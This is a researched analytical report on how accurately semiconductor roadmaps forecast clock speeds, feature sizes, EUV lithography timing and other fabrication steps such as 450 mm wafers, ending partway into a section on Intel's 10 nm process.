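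The 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap, the ITRS, forecast clock speeds well for the first few years. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) gives its targets as 1.7 GHz for 2001, 4.0 GHz for 2004 and 6.7 GHz for 2007. In November 2004 Intel released a 3.8 GHz Xeon, only 5% below that year's target. Clock speeds then nearly stopped rising. Almost ten years later, standard commercial processors had not doubled the Xeon's speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014).

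The authors of the 2005 edition still expected frequency to grow by about 17% a year through 2022. Two years later, in the *ITRS 2007 Edition Executive Summary*, they cut the rate to about 8%, starting from 4.7 GHz in 2007. Fifteen years of growth at 8% gives

4.7 GHz × 1.08^15 ≈ 14.9 GHz

The roadmap's table lists 14.3 GHz for 2022 because its yearly increases are slightly smaller than 8%. Growth of 17% a year from the same starting point would have given about 50 GHz.

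No chip sold in 2022 came close to either figure. Late that year, enthusiasts overclocked an Intel Core i9-13900K, running it beyond its rated speed, and reached a record 9.008 GHz, according to the encyclopedia article *Clock rate*. That was still 37% below the revised forecast, and the chips that people bought ran slower. The 2007 revision had halved the growth rate but was still much too optimistic. A later edition cut the rate to about 4%, which would have given 8.5 GHz in 2022, but it also measured frequency differently.

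#### The end of Dennard scaling

The cause was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together, the chip becomes faster without getting hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose a new generation shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 70% of its old length. Capacitance, the charge the transistor has to move per volt, also falls to 70% of its old value. If voltage falls by the same proportion, frequency can rise by a factor of 1.43. Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power as before. Each transistor also takes up 0.49 times its old area, so twice as many fit on the chip, each running 43% faster, and the total power stays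 the same.

If the voltage stays the same, the power per transistor is multiplied by 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, which is about 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

In the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage fast enough to keep pace with shrinking chip features. A transistor leaks some current even when switched off, and the leakage rises steeply as the voltage needed to switch it on falls. The layer insulating the gate had also become so thin that current escaped through it. The 2007 roadmap projected that the supply voltage would fall only from 1.1 volts in 2007 to 0.65 volts in 2022. If it had fallen in proportion to the planned wire spacing, it would have dropped below 0.2 volts.

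The roadmap assumed that buyers could afford to power and cool about 200 watts per chip, so it projected slower growth in clock speed than the transistors would allow. The group responsible for transistors kept its target of a 17% speed increase per year because each transistor could still have become faster, although the whole chip could not run that fast without overheating.

Engineers had foreseen the heat problem. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, presented a graph comparing the power density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. Yet in April 2002 Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, predicted processors with 10 billion transistors running at 30 GHz by 2010. Processors reached that transistor count somewhat late, but they did not reach that speed. *Looking to the Future* (2016), a review of the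 last ITRS, reports that Nvidia's P100 had 15 billion transistors in 2016.

Computing performance kept improving after clock frequencies stopped rising because designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023), Paolo Gargini, who chairs the IRDS, credits GPU accelerators with returning performance to its historical trend. A forecaster who had extrapolated total performance would have done much better than one who had relied on the roadmap's clock frequency, but only because parallelism took over as the source of improvement.

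### SRAM and low-k insulators

The error in clock frequency probably contributed to an error about SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. The ITRS's 2000 update predicted that SRAM would fill 94% of a chip by 2014. A very fast processor that handles one stream of instructions needs a lot of memory nearby to keep it busy. When clock speeds stopped rising, architects found many other uses for their transistors, including more processing cores. Semiconductor Engineering suggests that this shift is part of the reason the prediction failed.

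A rough calculation with 2016 chips shows how far off the roadmap's prediction was. *Looking to the Future* puts the largest caches of that year at 60 to 65 megabytes. At the usual six transistors per bit, 65 megabytes takes a little over 3 billion transistors, about a fifth of the number in a P100. The P100's own cache was smaller, so SRAM took up a much smaller part of it than the roadmap had predicted for any chip.

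The roadmap's record on low-k insulators is harder to measure. These materials separate the wires inside a chip, and k is the dielectric constant, which determines how much charge neighbouring wires hold between them. A lower k means faster signals and less wasted power, so each edition of the roadmap specified lower values. But the materials also have to survive etching, polishing and heat, and many promising ones were too weak.

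In what appears to be an unsigned comment below a Semiconductor Digest editorial on the 2013 edition, a materials researcher calls the ITRS projections for k "completely unrealistic for the past 15 years". The commenter blames engineering managers who ignored chemists, claims that honest scientists could see the failure coming by 1999, and guesses that companies wasted over a billion dollars on hopeless materials. The commenter worked on two of those materials, is plainly angry, and gives no figures to support the estimate. Still, the complaint points to a real weakness in the process, which was that a value chip designers needed could stay in the tables for years after materials experts had stopped believing in it.

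### Wire spacing and gate length

The roadmap's most accurate forecasts were for half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next). The 2001 edition, published at the height of concern about the red brick wall, projected 65 nm for memory chips in 2007, and the 2007 edition lists the same figure for that year. For logic chips, the 2001 edition projected 22 nm in 2016. The *ITRS 2.0 2015 Edition Lithography* chapter lists logic chips at 26 nm in 2015 and projects 18 nm for 2017, so the forecast made fifteen years ahead was right to within about a year.

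The 2007 edition also did well. It projected 18 nm for logic chips in 2018, the same figure the IRDS's lithography team listed in 2020. The evidence for 2020 is mixed. The 2007 edition projected 14 nm and the lithography team listed 15 nm, but EDACafe (2020) quotes other IRDS authors who put the most advanced logic shipped that year at a wire pitch of 36 nm, or a half-pitch of 18 nm. If they are right, the industry was about two years behind the 2007 schedule by then.

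The same 2007 table was badly wrong about gate length. It gave 7 nm for 2018, while the IRDS's table for that year has 20 nm. Narrower wires were mostly a printing problem, so when extreme ultraviolet lithography was late, factories could use multiple patterning on older machines. Extra printing passes could not fix the problem with shorter gates, which is that a very short gate loses control of the current beneath it.

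#### The 2015 edition and the 8 nm half-pitch

The last ITRS predicted half-pitch less accurately than an edition eight years older. It forecast 10 nm in 2021 and 6 nm in 2024. Five years later, the IRDS moved 10 nm to 2025, which left it nearly as far away as before. The IRDS no longer forecast 6 nm at all, and instead projected that half-pitch would reach 8 nm in 2028 and stay there through 2034.

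The actual figure for 2025 was probably a little behind even the new schedule. *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato* (benb, 2025), a SemiWiki forum summary of a roadmap from the Belgian research institute imec, gives a wire pitch of 22 nm in 2025, or a half-pitch of 11 nm. The 2007 edition forecast that half-pitch for 2022, so after eighteen years it was about three years early. The 2015 edition expected the half-pitch in 2024 to be little more than half the 2025 figure.

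The 8 nm value for 2028 now looks doubtful too. The IRDS's lithography team had already excluded it from the yellow cells in 2020 because two EUV exposures would not be enough to print it. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* (2022) still gives 2028. Veedrac's review reported a move from 2028 to 2033. If that move concerned this value, it must have come in a later edition. Another logic roadmap, described by Wccftech, has a wire pitch of 20 to 22 nm by 2028, which is a half-pitch of 10 to 11 nm and well above 8 nm.

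Even the industry roadmap's prediction of where shrinking would end has changed. In 2017, an IRDS white paper predicted that gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, would level off at 24 nm, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. The 2020 edition of the roadmap put that figure at 40 nm. A forecaster who treated 24 nm as the physical limit would have counted on more shrinking than the roadmap predicted three years later.

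| Quantity | Edition | Roadmap value | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory half-pitch, 2007 | 2001 | 65 nm | 65 nm |
| Logic half-pitch, 2016 | 2001 | 22 nm | 26 nm in 2015, 18 nm due in 2017 |
| Logic half-pitch, 2018 | 2007 | 18 nm | 18 nm |
| Logic half-pitch, 2024 | 2015 | 6 nm | About 11 nm in 2025 |
| Gate length, 2018 | 2007 | 7 nm | 20 nm |
| Clock frequency, 2022 | 2007 | 14.3 GHz | Below 9 GHz |
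| SRAM share of a chip, 2014 | 2000 | 94% | Not reached |

#### Early nodes and stacked memory

The industry also beat its roadmap at times. Semiconductor Engineering observes that new nodes tended to reach production sooner than the ITRS had scheduled, and *Looking to the Future* also found older ITRS predictions too slow. According to the *ITRS 2005 Edition Executive Summary*, many companies shortened the time between generations in the late 1990s from three years to between two and two and a half. Later nodes may appear early partly because node names are loosely defined. Half-pitch values, which don't have this problem, show that the schedule was realistic for a long time, even where the industry did not beat it.

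The 2007 edition's forecast for flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, was wrong about feature size, but buyers still got denser memory. It predicted that flash half-pitch would shrink every year to 9 nm in 2022. By 2015 the roadmap predicted that flat flash cells would stop shrinking for electrical reasons, and by 2020 manufacturers were increasing capacity by stacking cells, with features large enough that they no longer needed finer printing. The later editions predicted this change correctly, but only a few years ahead.

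A roadmap could also predict the right device but get its date wrong. The 2001 roadmap said manufacturers might adopt fin-shaped transistors by about 2007, but Intel did not do so until 2011.

### Were the numbers only targets?

A missed value in the ITRS can be counted as a failed prediction, because the 2001 edition describes its tables as "current best estimates of introduction timing". There is some case for treating the numbers as targets instead, since the same edition calls itself a "challenge" and asks what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. That case is weaker for the IRDS, which Gargini's editorial introduces as "a set of predictions". The 2020 lithography team wrote its chapter partly for analysts and researchers who want to know how the industry will evolve.

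The 2007 revision of the clock frequency is the best evidence that at least some of the roadmap's values were meant as forecasts. If 17% a year had only expressed what the industry needed, a slowdown would have been a reason to try harder. Instead, the roadmap cut the rate to reflect "recent on-chip frequency slowing trends" and the limit on power. The same note kept 17% for transistors and called it a target. The table therefore listed a forecast beside the result of a target, with only a footnote to explain the difference.

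The errors do not show the steady bias that stretch targets should produce either. Adding two years to every date would correct for such a bias, but it would have made the 2001 values for half-pitch worse and barely improved those for clock frequency. The roadmaps also varied in ambition. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that in July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who sat on the roadmap committee, called that year's proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several scaling parameters. The big cut to projected clock frequency came only two years later.

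Outsiders used the numbers as forecasts, whether or not they were intended that way. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart on the website for Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses data from a study of real computers for 1976–1999 and from the ITRS's 2002 update for 2001–2016.

Sebastian Nickel, a researcher who went through the old editions, emailed a number of industry insiders about the cuts made in 2007. He asked whether the people who wrote the earlier editions had failed to foresee the breakdown or had kept ambitious targets until they had to admit defeat. Most of those who replied explained the physics of Dennard scaling. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to judge "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He added that predicting the future is difficult, that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost, and that Texas Instruments had quit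 too early.

One reply from a retired engineer is weak evidence of what hundreds of authors believed, but it helps explain why sensible companies would work towards dates they doubted. In an invented example, a toolmaker has to spend $100 million to be ready for a new step and would earn $500 million if the step arrives on time. Preparing is profitable on average if the chance of an on-time arrival is above 20%. At 25%, the company should build the tool, even though a compute forecaster should expect the date to be missed three times out of four. The forecaster can't distinguish such a date from a likely one using the roadmap's tables, which give years and colours but no probabilities.

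## Why was extreme ultraviolet lithography late, and why did chips keep improving?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography reached commercial products in 2019, ten years later than toolmakers had predicted in 2003. For most of that delay, the wire spacing of logic chips stayed close to the 2007 roadmap's schedule. EUV was late mainly because its light source was too dim to expose wafers quickly. Chips kept improving because factories used the older light to print much finer features than the industry had expected.

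### How an EUV machine works

The finest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Lithography* (2005):

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. Engineers lower the factor k1 with better masks, light-sensitive coatings and process control, and ITRS put it at about 0.3 for the 45 nm generation. With that k1, 193 nm light and an aperture of 0.93, the formula gives 62 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the same k1 gives 12 nm even with a smaller aperture of 0.33.

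Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The machine makes the light from 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). A weak laser pulse first flattens each droplet so that the main pulse hits more of it. The main pulse, from a powerful carbon-dioxide laser, then turns the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light in all directions. The plasma is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, the only company that sells these machines. A large mirror collects some of the light, and further mirrors direct it onto the mask, which is a patterned mirror. A last set of mirrors projects a reduced image of the mask onto the wafer, where the light changes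 the chemistry of a coating called photoresist.

Very little of the extreme ultraviolet light reaches the wafer. Each mirror has alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum and reflects at most about 70% of the light that hits it. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013) describes a design with ten mirrors, which leaves at most about 0.7^10, or 2.8%, of the light. Other losses bring this below 1%. Making the light is inefficient too, since the planned 250-watt source needed a 43-kilowatt laser.

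### What a dim source costs

ITRS also gives a formula for the cost of printing one layer on one wafer. Simplified, it is

cost per exposure = yearly cost of machine, labour, space and materials ÷ good exposures per year + cost of mask ÷ wafers exposed per mask

A dim light source reduces the number of exposures per year but leaves most of the yearly cost unchanged. The table shows this effect for a hypothetical machine that costs $120 million, lasts five years and runs 75% of the time. The wafer rates come from Laser Focus World for 11 watts, Semiconductor Digest (2013) for 80 watts, and the trade-press article *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013) for the other two.

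| Source power | Wafers an hour | Status of the figure | Machine cost per exposure (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 W | Up to 7 | Customers' machines in 2012 | $522 |
| 80 W | About 58 | Goal for the end of 2013 | $63 |
| 125 W | 70 | Goal for late 2014 | $52 |
| 250 W | 125 | What chipmakers wanted | $29 |

With an 11-watt light source, a factory would have needed 18 machines to do the work of one machine with a 250-watt source, and no chipmaker could have sold the chips at a profit.

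### Predicted and actual dates

Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014) says that in the late 1990s the industry expected to use EUV for the 65 nm generation, which Intel scheduled for 2005–2006. This account was written some fifteen years later, but it fits what Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, has said about his own forecast. According to Hofman, Benschop "naively" predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted that EUV was 13 years late.

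Three often-repeated forecasts come from a 2014 talk by Wally Rhines, then head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics. According to Paul McLellan's account of the talk on SemiWiki, forecasts made in 2003, 2005 and 2006 predicted that EUV would arrive in 2009, 2011 and 2013, respectively. McLellan does not name the forecasters. The 2003 forecast matches one in *The Future of Semiconductor Lithography* (Trybula, 2003), a conference talk that took the date from the toolmakers' own estimates. Trybula worked at International SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers. The 2005 and 2006 forecasts have no confirmed author.

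*International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* was more cautious. It listed EUV as a possibility for the 45 nm generation in 2010, but as more likely for later generations, starting with 32 nm in 2013. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing* (2004) reported that a SEMATECH forum in January 2004 discussed a 2009 date for EUV, which might become 2012 if the industry adopted a rival method. The last forecast in the table is ASML's from early 2016, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*.

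The table counts 2019 as the actual date, when Samsung released the Galaxy Note10 phones, and takes "late 1990s" to mean 1998.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Predicted date | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Intel's timetable, as Nanowerk recalls it | 2005–2006 | 7–8 | 21 | 2.6–3.0 |
| 2003 | Trybula, from toolmakers' estimates | 2009 | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
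| 2003 | ITRS | 2013 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 2004 | SEMATECH forum | 2009, or 2012 | 5, or 8 | 15 | 3.0, or 1.9 |
| 2005 | Unconfirmed | 2011 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 2005 | ITRS | 2013 | 8 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 2006 | Unconfirmed | 2013 | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 2016 | ASML | About 2018 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

In 2003, toolmakers expected extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2009, six years away. By 2006, the date being cited was 2013, seven years away. The ITRS forecast was closer, perhaps because the chipmakers who would have to use the machines helped write it, but it was still six years early.

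Even the delivery of a production machine was a poor guide to when products would follow. The 2003 roadmap assumed that exposure tools had to be available one year before production. ASML shipped its first EUV production system, which VerWey calls "allegedly" production-ready, in 2013, and the first products followed six years later. A forecaster who waited for that shipment and then applied the one-year rule would have been five years early. Those first products were phones, and large AI processors came later.

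### The source-power record

According to Hofman, ASML expected optics to be the biggest problem until the German company Zeiss showed that it could make the mirrors. The light source then turned out to be much harder than expected. ASML's schedule, given in a 2005 talk that NIST published, was to go from a machine that printed fewer than 10 wafers an hour to one that printed 80 by 2009. In 2012, customers' machines were printing up to 7 an hour.

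The source's power also reached forecast levels late, by a similar amount. ElectroIQ (2011) reported in March that two rival source makers planned to reach 100 watts by the middle of that year. ASML had expected 250 watts in 2013, but its source supplier Cymer reported only 55 watts that year. In October 2013, ASML's chief executive answered a question about why the source had not yet reached 80 watts by saying, "We will reach the 80 watts."

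The figures also depended on whose machine they described. In April 2014 McLellan gave 80 watts as the best value, while Nanowerk reported 10 to 15 watts for existing machines and said that one delivered to TSMC had broken down. According to Bakshi's *EUV Lithography* (2015), light sources in factories passed 100 watts in early 2015, about three and a half years later than their makers had planned. ASML reported 200 watts a year later. The ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography* describes ASML's July 2017 announcement of 250 watts, which came four years late.

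Much of the gain came from the weak first laser pulse. Cymer presented early results with it in 2011, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to help pay for the work. ASML's engineers still needed several more years of modelling and experiments to understand the plasma well enough to use the pulse fully. An idea that works in principle can therefore be most of a decade away from a factory even when it is well funded.

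The measured power of the light source was a much better guide for forecasters than announced dates. In early 2013 the best source had 22% of the power it needed, and power then grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. In early 2016 it had 80%, and ASML's forecast then was only a year early. But power was not the only requirement. Customers' machines were still out of service too often, and engineers were still working on masks, photoresists and the thin films (pellicles) that keep dust off the masks.

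### How water replaced a new wavelength

The industry had planned a generation of machines using 157 nm light as a step between 193 nm light and EUV. In a 2003 talk, Trybula projected that they would be in production by 2007. The machines needed lenses made of calcium fluoride crystal, and ITRS listed the crystal's yield, cost and quality among the main difficulties. No affordable pellicle existed for the masks, which also had to stay in air almost free of water. Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* attributes the project's end to several materials problems and the economics of growing the crystals.

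The replacement was immersion lithography, which puts a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. Light has a shorter wavelength in water. The refractive index of water for this light is 1.44, so

193 nm ÷ 1.44 = 134 nm

In water, existing 193 nm light has a shorter effective wavelength than the new 157 nm light would have had in air. The resolution formula accounts for this through the numerical aperture, which water allows to exceed 1. *Shrink, an expanding*, a set of ASML slides from 2007, lists an aperture of 1.35, which lowers the half-pitch from 62 to 43 nm at a k1 of 0.3. The slides put the physical limit of k1 for a single exposure at 0.25, which gives a half-pitch of about 36 nm at that aperture.

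The industry changed course quickly. *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* (Berniker, 2003) reports that Intel decided in May 2003 to skip 157 nm light and use 193 nm light for its 45 nm generation, although ASML, Nikon and others had invested billions in 157 nm. The SEMATECH forum chose immersion eight months later. The 2003 edition of ITRS still listed 157 nm machines as a potential solution, but in 2005 ITRS stated that they were no longer expected to be used.

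Forecasts had long been too pessimistic about optical lithography, the older technology. The 2001 edition of ITRS listed the 45 nm generation and later ones as beyond its reach. The 2003 edition moved that limit to 32 nm, and the 2005 edition described even 32 nm as only "likely" to be out of reach. Much earlier, according to a talk recorded by the National Academies, engineers at Texas Instruments had expected optical lithography to reach its limit at about 1 micrometre (1,000 nm).

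Immersion also explains a small part of EUV's delay. The SEMATECH forum's two dates imply that adopting immersion would postpone EUV by about three years, because chipmakers would not need EUV as soon. But by 2012, chipmakers were paying to speed up EUV's development and still could not get a fast enough machine, so technical problems caused most of the ten-year delay.

### Multiple patterning

Immersion machines could print a half-pitch as small as about 40 nm in one exposure. To print finer patterns, factories turned to multiple patterning. In the simplest version, they split a layer between two masks, each with lines twice as far apart as in the finished pattern, and print one after the other. The two patterns have to line up almost perfectly.

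Another version needs only one exposure to produce the lines. The factory prints a set of lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each, and removes the original line, leaving two narrow lines in its place. This reduces the half-pitch from 40 nm to 20 nm. Repeating the film and removal steps produces four lines for each printed one and reduces the half-pitch to 10 nm. imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* calls this self-aligned quadruple patterning and describes it as well established. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory still needs extra masks to make gaps in them.

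The extra steps needed with immersion lithography were slow and expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* cites ASML's count of 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip with immersion and 9 with EUV. At a day or more per layer, the 25 extra steps keep a wafer in the factory almost a month longer. ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, said some 7 nm layers would need up to 13 passes, according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze says ASML*. ASML was trying to sell EUV machines, so its figures for immersion are probably at the high end of the range. But imec, which tested those machines, estimated that replacing three immersion exposures with one EUV exposure on one wiring layer would make a wafer 20% cheaper.

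Van den Brink argued that chipmakers would need EUV to make 7 nm chips economically. TSMC evidently disagreed, because in 2016 it planned only to "exercise" EUV at 7 nm and to adopt it for volume production at 5 nm, around 2020.

It is harder to say how much of EUV's development cost was due to the delay, because the industry would have had to spend much of it even if EUV had arrived on time. Nanowerk estimates that industry and governments had spent $15 billion to $20 billion on EUV by 2014, and ERC Association cites estimates of more than $20 billion by 2017. The billions invested in 157 nm machines are a clearer loss.

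#### How much progress did the delay cost?

By 2013, multiple patterning had taken EUV's place at the 14 nm generation, according to *The need for EUV lithography at advanced technology for sustainable wafer cost* (Mallik, Vansumere and colleagues, 2013). Imec's chief executive had warned a few months earlier that chips of that generation might deliver as little as half the usual 30% gain in performance. TOP500's *About Possible Foundries and Impossible Processes* reports a similar estimate of 15% to 20% from an imec lithography specialist. For the next generation, Banine claimed in *EUV lithography* (2013), an ASML presentation, that immersion would reduce chip area by only about 25%, compared with 50% for EUV.

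These estimates, which come from people who wanted EUV, imply that its absence delayed progress by about a year per generation. If a generation normally takes two years and improves performance by 30%, a gain of only 15% is equivalent to losing about eleven months. Reducing a chip's area by 25% instead of 50% fits 1.33 times as many chips on a wafer instead of twice as many. That shortfall, a factor of 1.5, is equivalent to losing about fourteen months if density doubles every two years.

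That is probably too high. *Moore's Law seen hitting big bump at 14 nm* (Design & Reuse, 2013) reports that imec also expected 14 nm wafers to cost 90% more than 28 nm ones because EUV machines were unavailable, and that Mark Bohr of Intel called the projection inaccurate. Intel was selling chips made without EUV, so Bohr was no more neutral than imec. The chips that factories made are better evidence. Logic half-pitch was on the 2007 roadmap's schedule in 2018 and at most about two years behind it in 2020, a delay of much less than a year per generation.

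Half-pitch doesn't measure cost, though, which matters to buyers of computing power. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* notes that "even with EUV", the price per transistor was no longer falling as fast as it had before double patterning and fin-shaped transistors. Delivering EUV machines on time would therefore have recovered only part of the lost cost reduction. The same article lists other ways chipmakers improved their products in the meantime, including new architectures, materials and packaging, but calls it "speculation" whether these would have come so far without the delay.

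### What one case can show

People usually conclude from this history that dates for new fabrication steps are unreliable and that computing progress continues anyway.

The table of missed dates overstates the evidence that such dates are unreliable. All eight forecasts are of one event and were wrong largely because of the same light source, and several probably draw on the same toolmakers' estimates. EUV is also famous because it was so late. Immersion lithography, which ITRS described in 2003 as a recent arrival, became the industry's choice within months, and hardly anyone cites it as a lesson about forecasting. A forecaster who doubled every predicted wait because of EUV would be relying on a single case chosen for its extreme result.

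The sceptics were wrong as well. McLellan wrote in 2014 that EUV would never work economically. In 2016 the lithography expert Chris Mack, who had once bet against EUV, saw a "real" chance that it would come too late for anyone to use. The first products made with it came out in 2019. The case shows that the uncertainty about when a single step will be ready can exceed ten years, even when the whole industry wants it and pays for it.

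The claim that chips keep improving when a manufacturing step is late depends on having a substitute like multiple patterning, which used machines that factories already owned and could be applied to one layer at a time. Chipmakers could also prepare it in parallel with EUV. In October 2013 ASML's customers planned a "double-litho" approach, starting the 10 nm generation with immersion lithography and switching individual layers to EUV when the EUV light source was ready. Intel had hedged in the same way. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel fellow gunshy about EUV future* reports that Intel promised 22 nm chips in 2011 and 15 nm chips in 2013 while doubting that EUV would be ready. Intel made its 22 nm chips without EUV, but their successor, by then called 14 nm, had not yet arrived in April 2014.

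A step without such a substitute could turn out very differently, as clock frequency did when voltages stopped falling. Mack also pointed out that the slowdown of Moore's law might give EUV time to catch up, so EUV arrived before the industry ran out of alternatives partly because the industry had slowed down. EUV's history is evidence about a ten-year delay, during which the substitute became more expensive with each generation. It gives no direct evidence of how long the leading factories could have continued if the EUV source had never reached 250 watts.

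## How often do planned fabrication steps fail, slip or arrive on time?

EUV lithography is only one case, and a forecaster needs a set of comparable past cases (a reference class) to estimate how often planned fabrication steps fail. Of ten other steps, four arrived about when the companies behind them had promised, two arrived years late, and four failed. These proportions depend heavily on who picks the cases, so the reasons for each outcome are more useful than the count.

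### 450 mm wafers

Many manufacturing steps process a whole wafer at once, so a bigger wafer spreads their cost over more chips. A 450 mm wafer has (450 ÷ 300)² = 2.25 times the area of today's 300 mm wafer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chipmakers have stopped beating the 450mm drums* puts the promised saving at 30%. To cut the cost per chip by that much at the same yield, the larger wafer must cost no more than 2.25 × 0.7 = 1.58 times as much to process. Furnaces treat whole wafers at once, so they could plausibly stay within that limit. Lithography machines expose a wafer one small field at a time, so they need roughly 2.25 times as long for the larger wafer.

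Earlier changes of wafer size favoured the plan to move to 450 mm. In *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?*, McLellan (2022) lists wafer sizes from 1 inch to 12 inches (300 mm), which imply at least five successful changes. The joint announcement *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008) notes that the first 200 mm factories opened in 1991 and the move to 300 mm began in 2001. The three companies chose 2012 for the next move, in line with that pace. A forecaster who took the five earlier changes as a reference class, and cautiously added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, would have put the chance of success at 6 in 7.

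Making 450 mm silicon wafers looked hard but possible. *450 mm Silicon* (Watanabe and Kramer, 2006) reports that the 2005 ITRS gave 2012 as the date for production. Wafer makers would have to grow silicon crystals 215 cm long that weighed 800 kg, but a growing crystal hangs from a thin neck, and a neck 3 mm across can hold only about 144 kg. A research company had already grown a 400 mm crystal by adding a clamp to carry the weight. A 450 mm wafer of the usual thickness, held at its edge, would also sag by 0.69 mm, compared with 0.14 mm for a 300 mm wafer. Watanabe and Kramer judged none of these problems decisive and called economics the most important open question.

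#### Who would pay?

McLellan cites Scotten Jones, who builds cost models of chip factories, as saying that Intel paid for much of the move to 150 mm wafers and IBM for much of the move to 200 mm. For 300 mm, chipmakers left much of the cost to the equipment companies, which took a long time to recover it. Chipmakers expected the same arrangement for 450 mm. Large toolmakers had publicly attacked the idea by 2010, years before the project ended (Castellano, 2010).

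Toolmakers objected to 450 mm wafers because one larger machine would do the work of about two smaller ones, so customers would buy about half as many. *What Happened To 450mm?*, by LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire, quotes the technology chief of the toolmaker Lam Research on spending "a whole bunch of money to cut my market size in half". He would have accepted this if he could charge twice as much per machine. Memory makers also said they would never adopt 450 mm, so toolmakers would have had to develop two versions of their leading machines.

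The move to 450 mm wafers did attract funding. In July 2012, Intel committed €553 million to ASML's research on 450 mm machines and €276 million to its research on EUV, along with advance purchase orders for both (Intel, 2012). The G450C consortium planned to spend about $825 million over five years, a little more than half of it from equipment suppliers, according to Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips*. New York State pledged another $200 million. G450C expected suppliers to deliver more than 25 machines in 2013 (G450C, 2013).

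Early in 2013 Intel also showed a fully patterned 450 mm wafer, but this gave little evidence about the machines that a factory would use. *ASML* (De Maesschalck, 2013) lists Molecular Imprints among the suppliers that helped to make the wafer. That company sold nanoimprint machines, which press a pattern into a coating like a stamp, and *450mm wafer patterning with jet and flash imprint lithography* (Thompson, Hellebrekers and colleagues, 2013) describes using the technique on wafers of this size. Nanoimprint was itself unproven, and ASML's 450 mm prototypes were not due until 2015.

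The project collapsed within about a year. Fudzilla's *Chipmakers brake on large wafer technology* (2014) reports a Wall Street Journal estimate that a 450 mm factory could cost up to $10 billion, compared with about $4 billion for a 300 mm one. If both processed the same number of wafers, the $10 billion factory would cost 2.5 times as much but process only 2.25 times the wafer area, so the building and equipment cost per chip would rise. Even at $8 billion, that cost would have fallen by only 11%.

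Samsung withdrew from the 450 mm wafer project, and TSMC lost enthusiasm when it found that toolmakers would not pay all the research costs. Intel, which had an empty factory building and too little work for its running factories, moved its people off the project in 2014. Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK* reports that ASML paused development until customers could say what they wanted and when. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that the consortium closed at the end of 2016. The only 450 mm factory has since shut down.

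The expected date for production on 450 mm wafers kept moving later. In 2006 production was expected in 2012, and by 2013 the date had moved to 2018. In May 2014 the analyst Dan Hutcheson expected it between 2020 and 2025, and in January 2017 he called 450 mm "probably dead for another five to 10 years".

The loss to AI compute was modest. Jones modelled a saving of 20% to 25%. A 25% saving gives 1.33 times as many dies per dollar, about a year of progress at the usual rate of price-performance improvement. Even that overstates the loss, because wafer processing is only a small part of the price of an AI chip.

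### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel's 10 nm process was about three years late, even though a single company owned it and was willing to pay for it. Intel planned to increase production in late 2016 but postponed this to 2018, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018). In December 2017, analysts still had no Intel 10 nm product to take apart (James, 2017). Intel sold a small number of 10 nm chips in 2018 and began to ship them in volume in 2019.

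The target was a density 2.7 times that of Intel's 14 nm process, where a normal generation aims for about 2 times. EUV was not ready, so Intel had to reach this density with immersion lithography and several new techniques at once:

- Self-aligned quadruple patterning printed the fins and the finest wires.
- Cobalt replaced other metals in the contacts and the lowest layers of wiring.
- The contact to a transistor's gate moved from beside the working area to directly above it, which saves space but leaves less room for error.
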